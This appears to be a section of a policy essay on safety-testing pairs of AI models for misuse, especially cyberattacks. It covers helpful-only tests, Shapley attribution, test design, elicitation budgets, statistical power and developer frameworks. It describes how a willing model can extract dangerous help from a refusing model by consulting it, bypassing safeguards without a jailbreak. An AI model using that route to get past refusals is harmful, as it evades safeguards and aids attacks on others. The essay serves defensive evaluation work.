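A measured ceiling applies only to the models that existed at the time. On a set of attack scenarios from Irregular, Claude Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced about two months later, completed 36.7%. Anyone using 29.2% as the limit for every pair of models would have had to raise it that June, at least for attackers with access to the newer model.

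A new release can also make an older open-weight model more dangerous, as the distillation experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues showed. The older model's developer can't test it with a model that doesn't exist yet, and can't recall the published weights once that model is released. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model remains in use.

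A defender of helpful-only tests can answer that the newer model's developer should measure the new ceiling. If the new model can't do the task even without refusals, partnering with it makes the older model no more dangerous than before, unless the older model has a special ability. This restores the bound only if the developer of each new strongest model tests it thoroughly and acts on the result. An old test of the older model can't replace the test of the new one.

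### When the case for safety depends on refusals

Developers justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They may argue that the model can't do the dangerous task, or accept that it can but argue that refusals and other safeguards will prevent people from using that ability.

A helpful-only test can support a claim that a model can't do something, but it can't show that safeguards work, because the version it tests has none. Suppose a helpful-only model solves 60 of 100 dangerous tasks, its released version refuses all of them, and the best willing model solves 30. An attacker with both the released model and the willing one can solve at least 30 tasks by using the willing one alone. If the ceiling argument holds for every task, the pair can solve at most 60. The safety case has to establish where the true figure lies between 30 and 60, and the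 tests don't show this.

A model can refuse every complete task and still answer questions that help with it, so testing its refusals more thoroughly may not be enough. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, consulting GPT-5 worked far better than the best jailbreak against it. A developer who tested only direct requests and jailbreaks would therefore have underestimated what the safeguards let through.

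This is the most serious weakness in relying on helpful-only tests, because it affects the most capable models. Developers can no longer convincingly claim that frontier models are incapable of hacking. GPT-5.5 has completed AISI's simulated network attack, so the safety of such a model depends on who can use it and what its safeguards stop. Testing the strongest model alone may be enough if it fails even with its refusals removed, but if it succeeds, the developer has to find out how much of its ability a willing partner model can obtain.

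### How much each model adds

Even a good test of a combination doesn't settle how much of the result to attribute to each model. In the flawed-code experiment by Jones and colleagues, Llama 2 70B solved 2.0% of the tasks when asked directly, Claude 3 Opus solved none, and the pair solved 42.7%. Adding Opus raises the success rate by 40.7 percentage points for an attacker who already has Llama, while adding Llama raises it by 42.7 points for one who already has Opus.

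These contributions add up to 83.4 points, almost twice the pair's total of 42.7. Each figure is correct, but adding them counts 40.7 points twice. The pair scores those points only when both models are present, so they are included in each model's contribution.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides such a total without double counting. It adds the participants one at a time, records how much each raises the total, and averages the results over every possible order. With two models there are only two orders:

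Llama's share = ½ × 2.0 + ½ × 42.7 = 22.35 points

Opus's share = ½ × 0 + ½ × 40.7 = 20.35 points

The shares of about 22 and 20 points add up to 42.7. Llama gets slightly more because it can solve a few tasks alone. The split weights the two orders equally, which is a convention about fairness rather than a finding about what happened.

Marginal risk depends on the order in which the models were released. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, before Claude 3 Opus existed, and Anthropic released Opus in 2024, when anyone could already download Llama. If these had been the only two models, Llama's release would have added 2.0 points on this test and Opus's would have added 40.7. A developer deciding whether to release Opus would need the 40.7 figure, because the Shapley share of about 20 would understate the effect of the release by about half.

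A model's marginal risk also depends on which other models are available. Llama and Claude 3 Sonnet, a less capable model than Opus, together solved 39.3% of the tasks. For an attacker who already had both, Opus would have added only 3.4 points, which is close to the experiment's margin of error. If all three models together do no better than the best pair, and the two Claude models without Llama still solve nothing, the Shapley shares become 28.6 points for Llama, 7.9 for Opus and 6.2 for Sonnet. Sonnet's availability thus lowers Opus's share from about 20 points to 8.

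This dependence on substitutes makes marginal risk useful for deciding whether to release a single model, since withholding it achieves little if attackers can use another that is almost as good. But it can also make a series of releases look safer than it is. If ten developers each release a model that adds 4 points to the success rate, the rate rises by 40 points, even though no single release adds much. Judging the total risk requires comparing the world after all ten releases with the world before the first.

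The Shapley split is an even poorer guide to responsibility. The calculation above leaves out the attacker, without whom neither model would have produced flawed code. If the attacker counts as a third participant, the shares become 14.6 points each for the attacker and Llama, and 13.6 for Opus. The attacker chose to cause harm but gets the same share as Llama, because the method measures only how much the result depends on each participant's presence. It ignores intention, legal duties, what each developer could have foreseen, and what each could reasonably have prevented. For example, Anthropic could have monitored or banned the account that consulted Opus, while Meta had no such control over downloaded copies of Llama.

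## How to test a combination of models

To find out how much of a refusing model's ability a willing partner can obtain, an evaluator has to run the two together. Suppose a developer is about to release a closed model that can write exploits but refuses to, and wants to know what a small criminal group could do with it. The test could go like this:

1. Name the threat and the attacker. The developer writes down the harm, the attacker's skill and budget, the models the attacker can get, and whether the attacker can try again after a failure.
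2. Choose a few partner models that this attacker could use.
3. Assign the roles. Here the new model would be the consultant and a willing partner the orchestrator.
4. Fix the harness, the tools and the budget per task for every setup.
5. Run the pair and its baselines on the same tasks, several times each. For this threat, the most useful baselines are the partner alone, the partner with a copy of itself as consultant, and the new model alone, both as released and in its helpful-only version.
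6. Count finished tasks, and record what each success cost.
7. Report the uncertainty, along with any comparison that showed no gain.

The right way to score the test depends on whether the attacker can retry. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from targets that change with each attempt, such as a login page that locks an account after repeated failures. Pass@k suits only resettable targets, so the paper recommends assessing the two kinds separately.

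The test network should also resemble a real one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress against the same target. An evaluator may want to measure this as a form of cooperation, but it can also spoil a comparison. If nobody restores the target between runs, the last setup tested will look better than it is.

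### Choosing partners

The most obvious partner is the strongest open-weight model in the relevant field, in a version without refusals, because any attacker can get one. For hacking, that was GLM-5.3 in late 2026. Such choices go out of date quickly. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, from August 2026, tested GLM-5.2 as one of the strongest models available, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the same month.

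Testing with one open-weight partner isn't enough, because models that score the same on their own can differ in how well they use help, as Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B did in Microsoft's experiment. Testing with two or three partners that don't refuse the task makes it less likely that evaluators will underestimate the danger because they chose a model that uses help poorly.

The previous model generation from the same developer will probably add less ability than an unrelated model would, because models from one developer tend to share mistakes. It is still worth including in the test because many attackers already have access to it, it may be cheaper, and its safeguards may be weaker.

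Specialised partners include vulnerability scanners and models with extra security training. They matter because the ceiling argument fails when a partner is better than the strongest model at even one step. If an attacker with a single model would use the same scanner, it belongs in the harness for every setup, so that its contribution isn't mistaken for a benefit of pairing.

The evaluator can use existing results to help choose a partner model. If the new model's helpful-only version fails 40 of 100 tasks, a partner that solves ten of those 40 is more promising than one that solves none, even if the second partner solves more of the 100 tasks overall. This method misses partners that are better than the new model at one step but can't finish any of the 40 tasks alone.

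### Reducing the number of cases

With m models and r roles, there are mʳ ways to assign the roles, since one model can fill several. Ten models give 100 assignments for two roles and 1,000 for three. If one of the ten is new, its developer needs to test only the assignments that include it, which is 19 of the 100 or 271 of the 1,000. In the two-role case, if the new model can only be a consultant to a different model, nine assignments remain.

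An evaluator can also try to use dominance to reduce the number of tests. If model A is at least as good as model B in a role, and just as willing and cheap, the evaluator doesn't need to test B in that role. But it is hard to know how good a model is in a role without testing it there. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested many combinations of designers and implementers. The table gives the share of software repairs solved by some of these combinations.

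| Designer | GPT-5.4 implements | Claude Opus 4.6 implements | MiniMax-M2.7 implements | GLM-5.1 implements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 66.4% | 60.1% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.1% | 49.1% | 20.2% | 52.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60.0% | 65.8% | 54.7% | 68.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.7% | 67.8% | 55.6% | 72.0% |

MiniMax solved only 20.2% when it filled both roles, but it was the implementer in the best pair. GPT-OSS-20B solved 8.1% in both roles, yet its designs helped GLM-5.1 far more than Opus's designs did. An evaluator who dropped these two models because of their own scores would have found a best pair at 71.6% instead of 76.2%. Dominance is therefore a reasonable way to save money, but the evaluator should still test a few of the rejected pairs. These erratic differences may also come partly from a harness that suits some pairs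 badly.

In the same study, Jiang and colleagues found that the gain depends heavily on the baseline, even when costs are equal. They estimated that the best pair gained 44 points over a mixture of its two members' single-model teams at the same cost, but 8 points over the best single-model team of any kind at that cost.

Evaluators can also save work by starting with the worst case. They put the new model's helpful-only version in the role where it can contribute most and pair it with the best model that doesn't refuse the tasks. If this pair can't do the tasks, the released version probably can't help a partner do them either, and the evaluators can skip many of the remaining tests.

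To find which role matters most, Jiang and colleagues test every combination of a weak and a stronger model across the roles, which takes four teams for two roles and eight for three. They divide the total improvement between the roles using Shapley values. On clinical-records tasks, a stronger designer added 29.0 points and a stronger implementer added 3.0. On questions about financial documents, a stronger designer subtracted 5.7 points and a stronger implementer added 34.3.

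An evaluator could then keep the same model in the less important role and search only for the best model in the other. But which role matters more can change as models improve. On software repairs, a better implementer added nothing with one family of small open-weight models but added 22.6 points with stronger models.

### Screening on fewer tasks

Running only part of the task set first can eliminate weak pairs. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed completed benchmark results to find how many tasks were needed to reach the full run's verdict on which of two systems was better. The rule for accepting a partial run allowed few wrong verdicts and at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. On AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, 15% of the tasks were enough. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, required 90%, and on the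 related SWE-bench Lite even 95% was not enough.

On SWE-bench Lite, fewer tasks were enough to test only whether one system led by at least 5 or 10 points. Screening can therefore remove pairs that are far behind, but it ranks close ones poorly. Huang recommends leaving close comparisons unresolved and warns that choosing the cheapest tasks can leave out the ones that would separate two systems. A screening set should include some tasks of every kind.

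Jiang and colleagues also tried selecting a pair of models using only half the tasks. The pair they chose most often across five random splits was the best on the full set in four of five fields and second best in the other. They could have chosen a different pair from any single split, so this result somewhat overstates how reliable one round of screening would be.

The pair of models that scores highest in a large screening round tends to have been lucky. If 100 pairs each have a 50% chance of solving each of 43 tasks, the highest score will still be about 69% on average. The evaluator should therefore retest the selected pairs on tasks that were not used to select them.

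### How much elicitation is enough

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that elicitation should show what a motivated bad actor could get out of a model with comparable effort. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds that attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing power, so the right amount of effort depends on the attacker in the threat description. AISI's checklist includes setting a proper baseline, running a pilot study, and finding and fixing serious failures.

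Wei and colleagues measured what an attacker could gain without help from a stronger model. Their agent, which used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, had a budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, worth less than $36. Its success rate on 36 hacking tasks from a competition for high-school students rose from 58% to over 81%.

The study tested five ways to improve a model's results: more attempts, more steps per attempt, instructions that the model revised after each failure, further training, and a search for a better harness. Revised instructions worked best. Training the model on just 33 of its own successful runs also improved its results on new tasks, but longer training made its attempts less varied, so retries helped less. The search found better harnesses, although the results varied a lot between rounds.

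The 40% gain is the difference between the results of one attempt and of many, so part of it comes from retrying. It applies to targets that can be reset and would be smaller where the attacker has only one chance.

The token limit has a large effect on results in harder hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 71 hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

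The table compares these results with others on software tasks, including the harness that Claude Opus 5.5 built for Gemma-4-31B.

| Kind of effort | Source | Tasks | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised instructions and retries, for under $36 | Wei and colleagues | Beginner-level hacking | From 58% to over 81% |
| 50 million tokens instead of 10 million | AISI | Hacking | About 8% of tasks newly solved |
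| More tokens than tests usually allow | McFadyen and colleagues | Command-line work; software repair | 1.3 points; 0.3 points |
| Repeated submissions | McFadyen and colleagues | Command-line work; software repair | 10.4 points; 14.4 points |
| A harness built by a stronger model | Lbath and colleagues | Repair of vulnerabilities | From 45.5% to 77.7% |

These gains overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. The repeated-submission scores also count a task as solved if any submission was right, which is realistic only for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has succeeded.

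*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that fine-tuning is the method evaluators most often leave out, and that companies underestimate risk when they don't test versions fine-tuned for a dangerous task. Testing these versions matters most for the open-weight model in the combination, because any attacker can fine-tune it. It also matters for the closed model if the company lets customers fine-tune it or if someone could steal the weights.

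The evaluator should put as much effort into improving each baseline as into improving the pair. If the evaluator spends two weeks on the pair's instructions and an afternoon on the single model's, the measured gain will include the effect of the extra work. The evaluator should also use practice tasks to make these improvements, because tuning on the test tasks inflates the final score.

The report should then describe the full test setup. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation setup is only a claim about one testing configuration. Jiang and colleagues record the exact model version, instructions, tools and price list for every run, which lets others repeat a comparison after the models have changed.

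### Choosing a budget

Testing at a single budget can miss what an attacker with more money could do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success as a curve over spending and comparing models at the same spending levels. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) avoids a separate experiment for each budget by running each task once with a high limit and calculating what the agent would have finished under lower limits. This may slightly understate results at low budgets if an agent that knew it had less money would have worked differently.

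Irregular proposes a further measure, cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and one in five succeeds, a success costs $50. In the joint study with AISI, cost per success first fell as the budget per attempt rose, because more attempts succeeded, and then rose as extra tokens went into runs that failed anyway. The budget at which cost per success is lowest is a good estimate of what a criminal motivated by money would spend per attempt. It is too low for an attacker determined to reach one particular target, so the evaluator should extend some runs well beyond it.

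### Setting a safety margin

Even careful elicitation measures only what people can do with the models now, and a released model stays in use while harnesses improve and prices fall. AISI's protocol cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Evaluators therefore set the score that triggers action below the score they consider dangerous.

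The size of this margin is a forecast. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises hacking success by roughly the same number of points. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which works out at about 5.4 points per doubling. Suppose a developer considers a 40% success rate dangerous. Before the next test, it expects prices to fall to a quarter, which allows two doublings for the same money, and better harnesses to add 10 points. It should then act once a pair reaches

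40 − 2 × 5.4 − 10 = 19%.

A developer should publish the assumptions behind its safety margin, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the margin is large enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company only 25% for explaining how it allows for later improvements, and calls for details of which improvements it assumed and how it forecast them. For a pair of models, the forecast also has to account for better partner models, which other companies may release at any time.

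### What 43 tasks can show

Each hacking benchmark in the Microsoft experiment had 43 usable tasks. If a pair solves half of them, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 43) = 7.6 percentage points.

The usual 95% range is about twice that in each direction, from 35% to 65%. This uncertainty is nearly as large as the safety margin in the example above.

Comparing two scores is even harder because both are uncertain. If the evaluator treats the scores as independent, the true difference must be about 30 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

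A paired comparison does better. The evaluator gives both setups the same tasks and looks only at the tasks on which their results differ, since a task that both solve or both fail says nothing about which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that such a test will usually detect:

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × √(d / n),

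where d is the share of tasks with different results and n is the number of tasks. The factor of 2.80 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. The last two columns of the table use the rates from Liu and Han's tests for switching models (26%) and for switching harnesses or simply rerunning (13%).

| Tasks | Standard error of a 50% score | Detectable difference, unpaired | Paired, 26% of results differ | Paired, 13% of results differ |
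|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 7.6 points | 30 points | 22 points | None |
| 172 | 3.8 points | 15 points | 11 points | 8 points |
| 450 | 2.4 points | 9 points | 7 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 6 points | 4.5 points | 3 points |

With 43 tasks and 13% of results differing, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 15 points, but two setups that differ on 13% of tasks can be at most 13 points apart. Liu and Han likewise find that no difference between harnesses on their 45 tasks has an 80% chance of detection. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, but pairing can have about the same effect without adding any. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), pairing cut the detectable difference on 84 programming tasks from 18.3 to 9.2 points.

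*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that an exact paired test needs at least six differing results, all in the same direction, to reach significance. Five would occur by chance 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. On 43 tasks, a pair of models must therefore solve six tasks that its baseline fails, a gain of 14 percentage points, and fail none that the baseline solves.

Gemma-4-31B solved three more BountyBench tasks with GPT-5.5, which is fewer than the test requires. Its eight extra CyBench tasks would be enough, but the test isn't valid there because the set included only tasks that Gemma had already failed.

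*Consistency Is Not Correction* calculates that 157 tasks are enough to detect a true gain of 5 percentage points if help never turns a success into a failure. The number rises to about 800 if 26% of tasks have different results with and without help. The widely used hacking benchmarks together contain far fewer tasks than that, so detecting small gains from cooperation requires new tasks or many more runs.

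### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs remove only some of the uncertainty. If a pair has a 50% chance of solving each of the 43 tasks, ten runs per task reduce the standard error from 7.6 to 2.4 points. But if the pair always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, ten runs give the same score as one, and the uncertainty about how it would do on other tasks stays at 7.6 points.

Real models fall between these extremes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that in paired comparisons the variation between runs is usually larger than the variation between tasks, so repeated runs are worthwhile. On a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result. Pairing alone or averaging over many runs alone lowered this to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4. In an example from *Adding Error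 Bars to Evals* (2024), using ten runs per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

These formulas work badly for success rates near 0% or 100%, where many dangerous-capability results lie. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the standard approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a pair of models fails all 43 tasks, the calculated standard error is zero, but a pair with a true success rate of almost 7% would also fail them all 5% of the time. An evaluator should report that rate as an upper limit instead of reporting "0%".

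Tasks that share material provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. The 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* use only 11 game worlds, so its analysis also treats each world as a unit. Hacking tasks based on the same program need similar treatment.

The number of comparisons also affects how small a difference a test can detect. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) compares 78 pairs of systems, and correcting for all of them raises the smallest difference it can detect by about half. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after such a correction. For dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect is worse than a false alarm, so it makes more sense to screen many pairs with a lenient threshold and then confirm a few on new tasks.

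Wang and Huang put the smallest detectable difference between harnesses at 22 to 39 points for 18 tasks, depending on the model. A study of that size can still reveal a large danger, such as a willing model that solves almost nothing alone but most tasks with a consultant. It can't support a claim that cooperation adds nothing.

### When to test again

A result for a pair becomes outdated when either model, the harness or the price changes. The most important reason to retest is a new willing partner that is clearly better than those in the last test. For an open-weight model that is already public, a new closed model can be just as important a reason.

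Evaluators who wait for a new version name before retesting could miss a large gain in capability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, under the same name, completed both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that no model had completed before.

When a new harness becomes available, the evaluator should first run a quick check on tasks that the pair of models narrowly failed with the old one. If the pair still solves none of them, a full test can probably wait. If it solves several, the old result is no longer a useful upper limit on what the pair can do, although the evaluator has to rerun the old harness on the same tasks to check that the pair didn't just get lucky on another try.

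If prices fall, the evaluator may not need to do any new runs. If the original runs continued well beyond what the attacker could afford at the time, the evaluator can read the new result from the existing curve. At 5.4 points per doubling, a tenfold price cut would add about 18 points for the same money, which could easily eliminate a safety margin.

The tasks may also need replacing. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's narrower hacking suite on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. No partner can improve on that score, so testers can no longer use those tasks to measure a gain from cooperation when the model uses its full abilities.

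### Cost and the lack of a natural end

A critic could object that there is always another partner model, role or harness to test, so a developer could spend its whole safety budget on pairs that no attacker will use.

Testing every combination of models is expensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average. At that price, testing one assignment of models to roles, with five runs on each of 100 tasks, would cost $5,000. Testing every assignment of ten models would cost $500,000 for two roles (100 assignments) and $5 million for three roles (1,000 assignments).

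The test for the criminal group is much cheaper. With three partners, it takes 11 setups and costs $55,000. Each partner needs three setups (the pair, the partner alone, and the partner with a copy of itself), and the new model needs two. Adding a partner later costs $15,000. These amounts leave out staff time and the screening round, but a company that trains frontier models can afford them.

The objection would also rule out testing single models, which has no natural end either. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its paper that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and calls the right amount of elicitation an open question. Evaluators still test single models, and they stop once they have put in more effort than the attacker plausibly would. The same rule can limit which partners, roles and budgets they test for a pair of models.

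Wei and colleagues suggest stopping when extra attempts and steps no longer raise the score. That would be a better rule for tasks where scores level off, but the hacking scores in the study by McFadyen and colleagues were still rising at the highest budget. For such tasks, testers have to base the limit on the attacker's budget, and a developer that worries about states as well as criminals will need a much larger test.

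Tests of pairs compete with other safety work. Better harnesses, retries and larger budgets often raise scores more than a second model does, and a developer can measure those gains with its own model. The developer should therefore test the helpful-only version thoroughly first. If that version fails by more than the safety margin, testing a few pairs with specialised partners is enough. If it succeeds, testing the released model with willing partners becomes more urgent than further work on its maximum score.

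## What developers and governments now require

The current safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't require evaluators to test a new model together with another company's model. They use other companies' models mainly as a baseline for marginal risk.

A safety framework lists the abilities that a developer considers dangerous, how it will test for them and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, they have since served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, so what a company writes in its framework can become legally binding.

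### Three company frameworks

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August. OpenAI still applied the framework's thresholds to a new model in September.

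| Developer | What the framework covers | Allowance for better harnesses | Role of other companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds for "AI systems"; reports on its own models | No specific rule, but a new report every three to six months | Baseline for marginal risk |
| OpenAI | Frontier models and major agentic systems | Tests with the best available harnesses, and treats the results as a lower bound | Baseline for marginal risk |
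| Google DeepMind | Models, and systems that people will probably build with them | Tests with suitable harnesses, and keeps a safety buffer | Baseline for marginal risk |

The word "system" can cover cooperating models, because an agent can include more than one model. But Anthropic and OpenAI mainly assess what they develop and deploy, and an attacker's orchestrator running on someone else's open-weight model is neither company's product. Google DeepMind also aims to test "systems that will likely be produced with the model". If Google expects criminals to connect its model to an open-weight model that complies with harmful requests, this would include testing the pair. However, the company promises only to "seek to" do this, and it decides which systems are likely.

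Google DeepMind also accepts the risk of any model below all its thresholds, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to serious harm. Each critical threshold is the smallest set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm. A model with half of those abilities would stay below the threshold, even if a freely available partner had the other half. DeepMind's inference is therefore safe only if evaluators tested the model in the combinations attackers would use.

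Elsewhere in the framework, Google DeepMind does recognise that models work together. It expects faster AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It gives this as a reason not to demand the most expensive security at that level, since a thief who stole one model's weights would get only part of the system. The same observation would support testing systems of models for misuse, but Google DeepMind doesn't draw that conclusion in the framework.

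Anthropic's policy has a different gap. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks, so no result from a hacking test with two models could cross a threshold, even though most of the evidence about cooperating models comes from hacking. Anthropic does act on cyber risk outside these thresholds, as when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for cyberattacks.

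### Harnesses and elicitation

OpenAI gives the most specific instructions. Its evaluators should approximate everything the attacker in the threat model could get out of the new model. They use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should also consider fine-tuning. OpenAI regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to follow new elicitation techniques and reassess its tests as needed.

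These instructions allow evaluators to test models working together, since a harness can call a second model, but they don't require it. An evaluator who tested only the new model in a good harness would still comply.

They also cover only what the model can do, because OpenAI handles safeguards in a separate report. Such a report can claim that malicious users can't obtain a dangerous ability because the model refuses harmful tasks and resists jailbreaks. Consultation directly challenges that claim, since it needs no jailbreak. The other possible claims, that monitoring will catch misuse in time or that only trusted people have access, could still hold.

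Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to give a warning before a model reaches a critical level between full assessments. It may test more often if progress makes the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level too small. However, it repeats the full assessment only when a new version of the model has meaningful new abilities or performs much better. If a better harness or partner model makes an unchanged model more dangerous, Google has to detect the change through its monitoring after release.

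Anthropic's rules used to be more precise. Its first policy, from 2023, gave figures such as 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a requirement to match the effort attackers would probably make and to estimate how later research would improve results. It also required a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current version has no rule on harnesses or elicitation. It commits Anthropic only to "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk.

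Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That is a fair reason not to fix a percentage of compute, since methods go out of date, but a weaker one for dropping the requirement to match the attacker's effort, which doesn't depend on any particular method.

The policy's fixed schedule partly makes up for this. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, whether or not they have changed. Anthropic can therefore include a new open-weight partner model or a better harness in the next report, whereas a rule triggered only by a new version of the developer's own model would miss it. But Anthropic can write the report without running new tests.

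### Other models as a baseline

All three companies define at least some dangerous abilities relative to a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its threshold on novel weapons, and Google DeepMind's baseline assumes no generative AI.

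A fixed baseline keeps a series of releases from looking safe just because each one adds little marginal risk. The companies consider current models later, when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind considers the added risk probably low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. To do so, it must judge that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

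Anthropic must still report the absolute risk of its models. If it justifies going ahead despite high industry-wide risk partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must explain how those rivals' abilities and safeguards affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

In these comparisons, developers look for models that could substitute for their own. OpenAI reviews other companies' models that "have crossed the capability thresholds", and Google DeepMind gives the example of a rival model at the same level. A much weaker model doesn't qualify, so a review of Claude 3 Opus would have left out Llama 2 70B, the model it was paired with in the best-known result by Jones and colleagues.

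A strong open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 would enter the comparison only as evidence that a new release adds little. But an attacker could also make the release more dangerous by having the open-weight model send queries to it. Developers should therefore ask whether an attacker could use the other model instead of theirs or combine the two. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could cover combined use, but only if its evaluators look for models that could work with the new release as well as models that could replace it.

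### Laws and official guidance

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both its official framework under California's law and its public summary under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says that its *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The legal document covers a model's material contribution to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack by a small group with two ordinary models is more likely to reach the lower thresholds.

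OpenAI again treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, and says it will use suitable safety margins. When it accepts a risk, it also records "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The release of a much better open-weight partner model is one such condition. If OpenAI named it in advance, the company would have a clear reason to test again when it happened, without any change in the law.

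The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign it must still comply with the act.

The code's safety and security chapter comes closer than the company frameworks to covering cooperation. Signatories commit to elicitation that matches the abilities of realistic attackers and uses the harnesses and tools that people are likely to use. They also agree to consider the software that others may foreseeably integrate a model into. The chapter lists access to other AI models, and interactions with them, as possible sources of risk. A signatory that expects attackers to pair its model with an open-weight one therefore has good reason to test the pair. But the chapter doesn't prescribe that test, and a company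 could argue that considering the interaction on paper was enough.

American federal guidance on these tests is voluntary. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a second draft of guidance on misuse. It advises developers to consider the skills and resources of likely attackers. A year later, CAISI published a draft on automated benchmarks that advises evaluators to choose the harness and budget deliberately and report both.

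AISI's published methods don't bind developers either. Its elicitation protocol matches the evaluator's effort to the attacker's resources, which implies that an evaluator should have access to a second model whenever the attacker would have one.

The legal duties in California and the EU are fairly general. Companies must assess serious risks and follow the procedures they publish. A company would have to test a particular pair of models only if those duties were interpreted to require it, or if it had written the test into its own framework.

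### What developers report in practice

No system card published by early December 2026 appears to go beyond the rules by testing a dangerous task with a newer model as the designer and an older one as the implementer.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had described the evidence as preliminary.

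This agrees with the framework's wording, since the threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model". Astra already crosses the highest threshold with tools, so finding a partner that raises its maximum score would not change its classification. It would therefore be far more useful to test how much a willing model could obtain from the released version.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. An assessor could include an open-weight orchestrator in a test of safeguards if the agreed scope allows it.

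### Who should test combinations

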